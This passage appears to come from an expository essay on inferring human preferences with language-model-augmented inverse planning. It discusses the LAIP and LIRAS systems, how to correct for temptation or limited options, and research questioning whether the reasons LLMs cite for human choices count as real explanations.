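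*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes the other system, LAIP. Here the language model lists possible preferences and estimates how likely someone with each preference would be to take each action. The system then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. In one test, a person walks past an open Chinese restaurant and an open Mexican one, discovers that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and returns to the Chinese one. LAIP assigned 48.4% probability to the sensible reading, that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o, which supplied LAIP's estimates, assigned that reading 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when told to reason step by step.

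In another example, a simulated colleague eats four meals but chooses freely at only one, because of illness or a lack of options at the others. GPT-4o alone inferred that the colleague liked plain food. LAIP put more weight on the colleague's real preferences, for Thai and Indian food, because it had estimated how likely each meal would be if the colleague preferred something else.

Both systems can correct for a false belief or a lack of options, but neither paper tests temptation. LIRAS uses the noisy-rational model, so it would treat the smoker's cigarettes as evidence of a wish to smoke. LAIP is more flexible, because the language model could assign a high probability to smoking after dinner even for someone who wants to quit, but the result depends on how well the language model predicts people. If it overestimates how rational they are, it will underestimate that probability, and Bayes'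 rule will carry the error into the inferred wants.

### Plausible reasons and real ones

An error model is meant to explain why someone acted as they did, so an observer who gets one from a language model needs some reason to trust the explanation. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that researchers often mistake other achievements, such as correct predictions and plausible reasons, for explanation. A language model may produce both without having identified what led the person to choose.

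Wang's main example is a language model that predicts people's choices between gambles and cites loss aversion as a reason. A second model, given only the choice and some textbook psychology, could produce the same reasons. To show that loss aversion explains the choices, researchers would need evidence that distinguishes it from other explanations. They could describe the same gamble in terms of losses instead of gains and check whether people's choices shift as loss aversion predicts, or test whether the model can identify loss aversion in simulated people known to have it. Even then, Wang would credit the model only with explaining that kind of choice in that kind of person.

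Reading the model's step-by-step reasoning isn't enough, because the written steps may not be what produced its prediction. Even if they are, they show how the model reached the prediction, not how the person reached the decision.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, give an example of language models and people making similar choices for different reasons. They asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4, to choose between standard and premium products. Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase was a treat than when it was routine. According to the theory they tested, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models where they could measure this, both changes appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and situation.

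People also invent reasons, and Wang cites experiments in which they gave convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made. Wang argues that language models aren't being held to a higher standard, because psychologists don't take people's accounts at face value either.

How much this matters depends on how the observer uses the explanation. Horter and colleagues' judge only has to recognise suspect labels, which it can do without knowing why someone got the Linda problem wrong. An observer who corrects for an error needs the right explanation, because different errors imply different wants. If a language model's explanation is that the smoker lit up because of a craving, the observer could check whether the smoker smokes less when no cigarettes are in sight, or agrees in advance to have them locked away. These tests could show that a craving caused the smoking, but someone would still have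 to decide that the craving isn't part of what the smoker wants.
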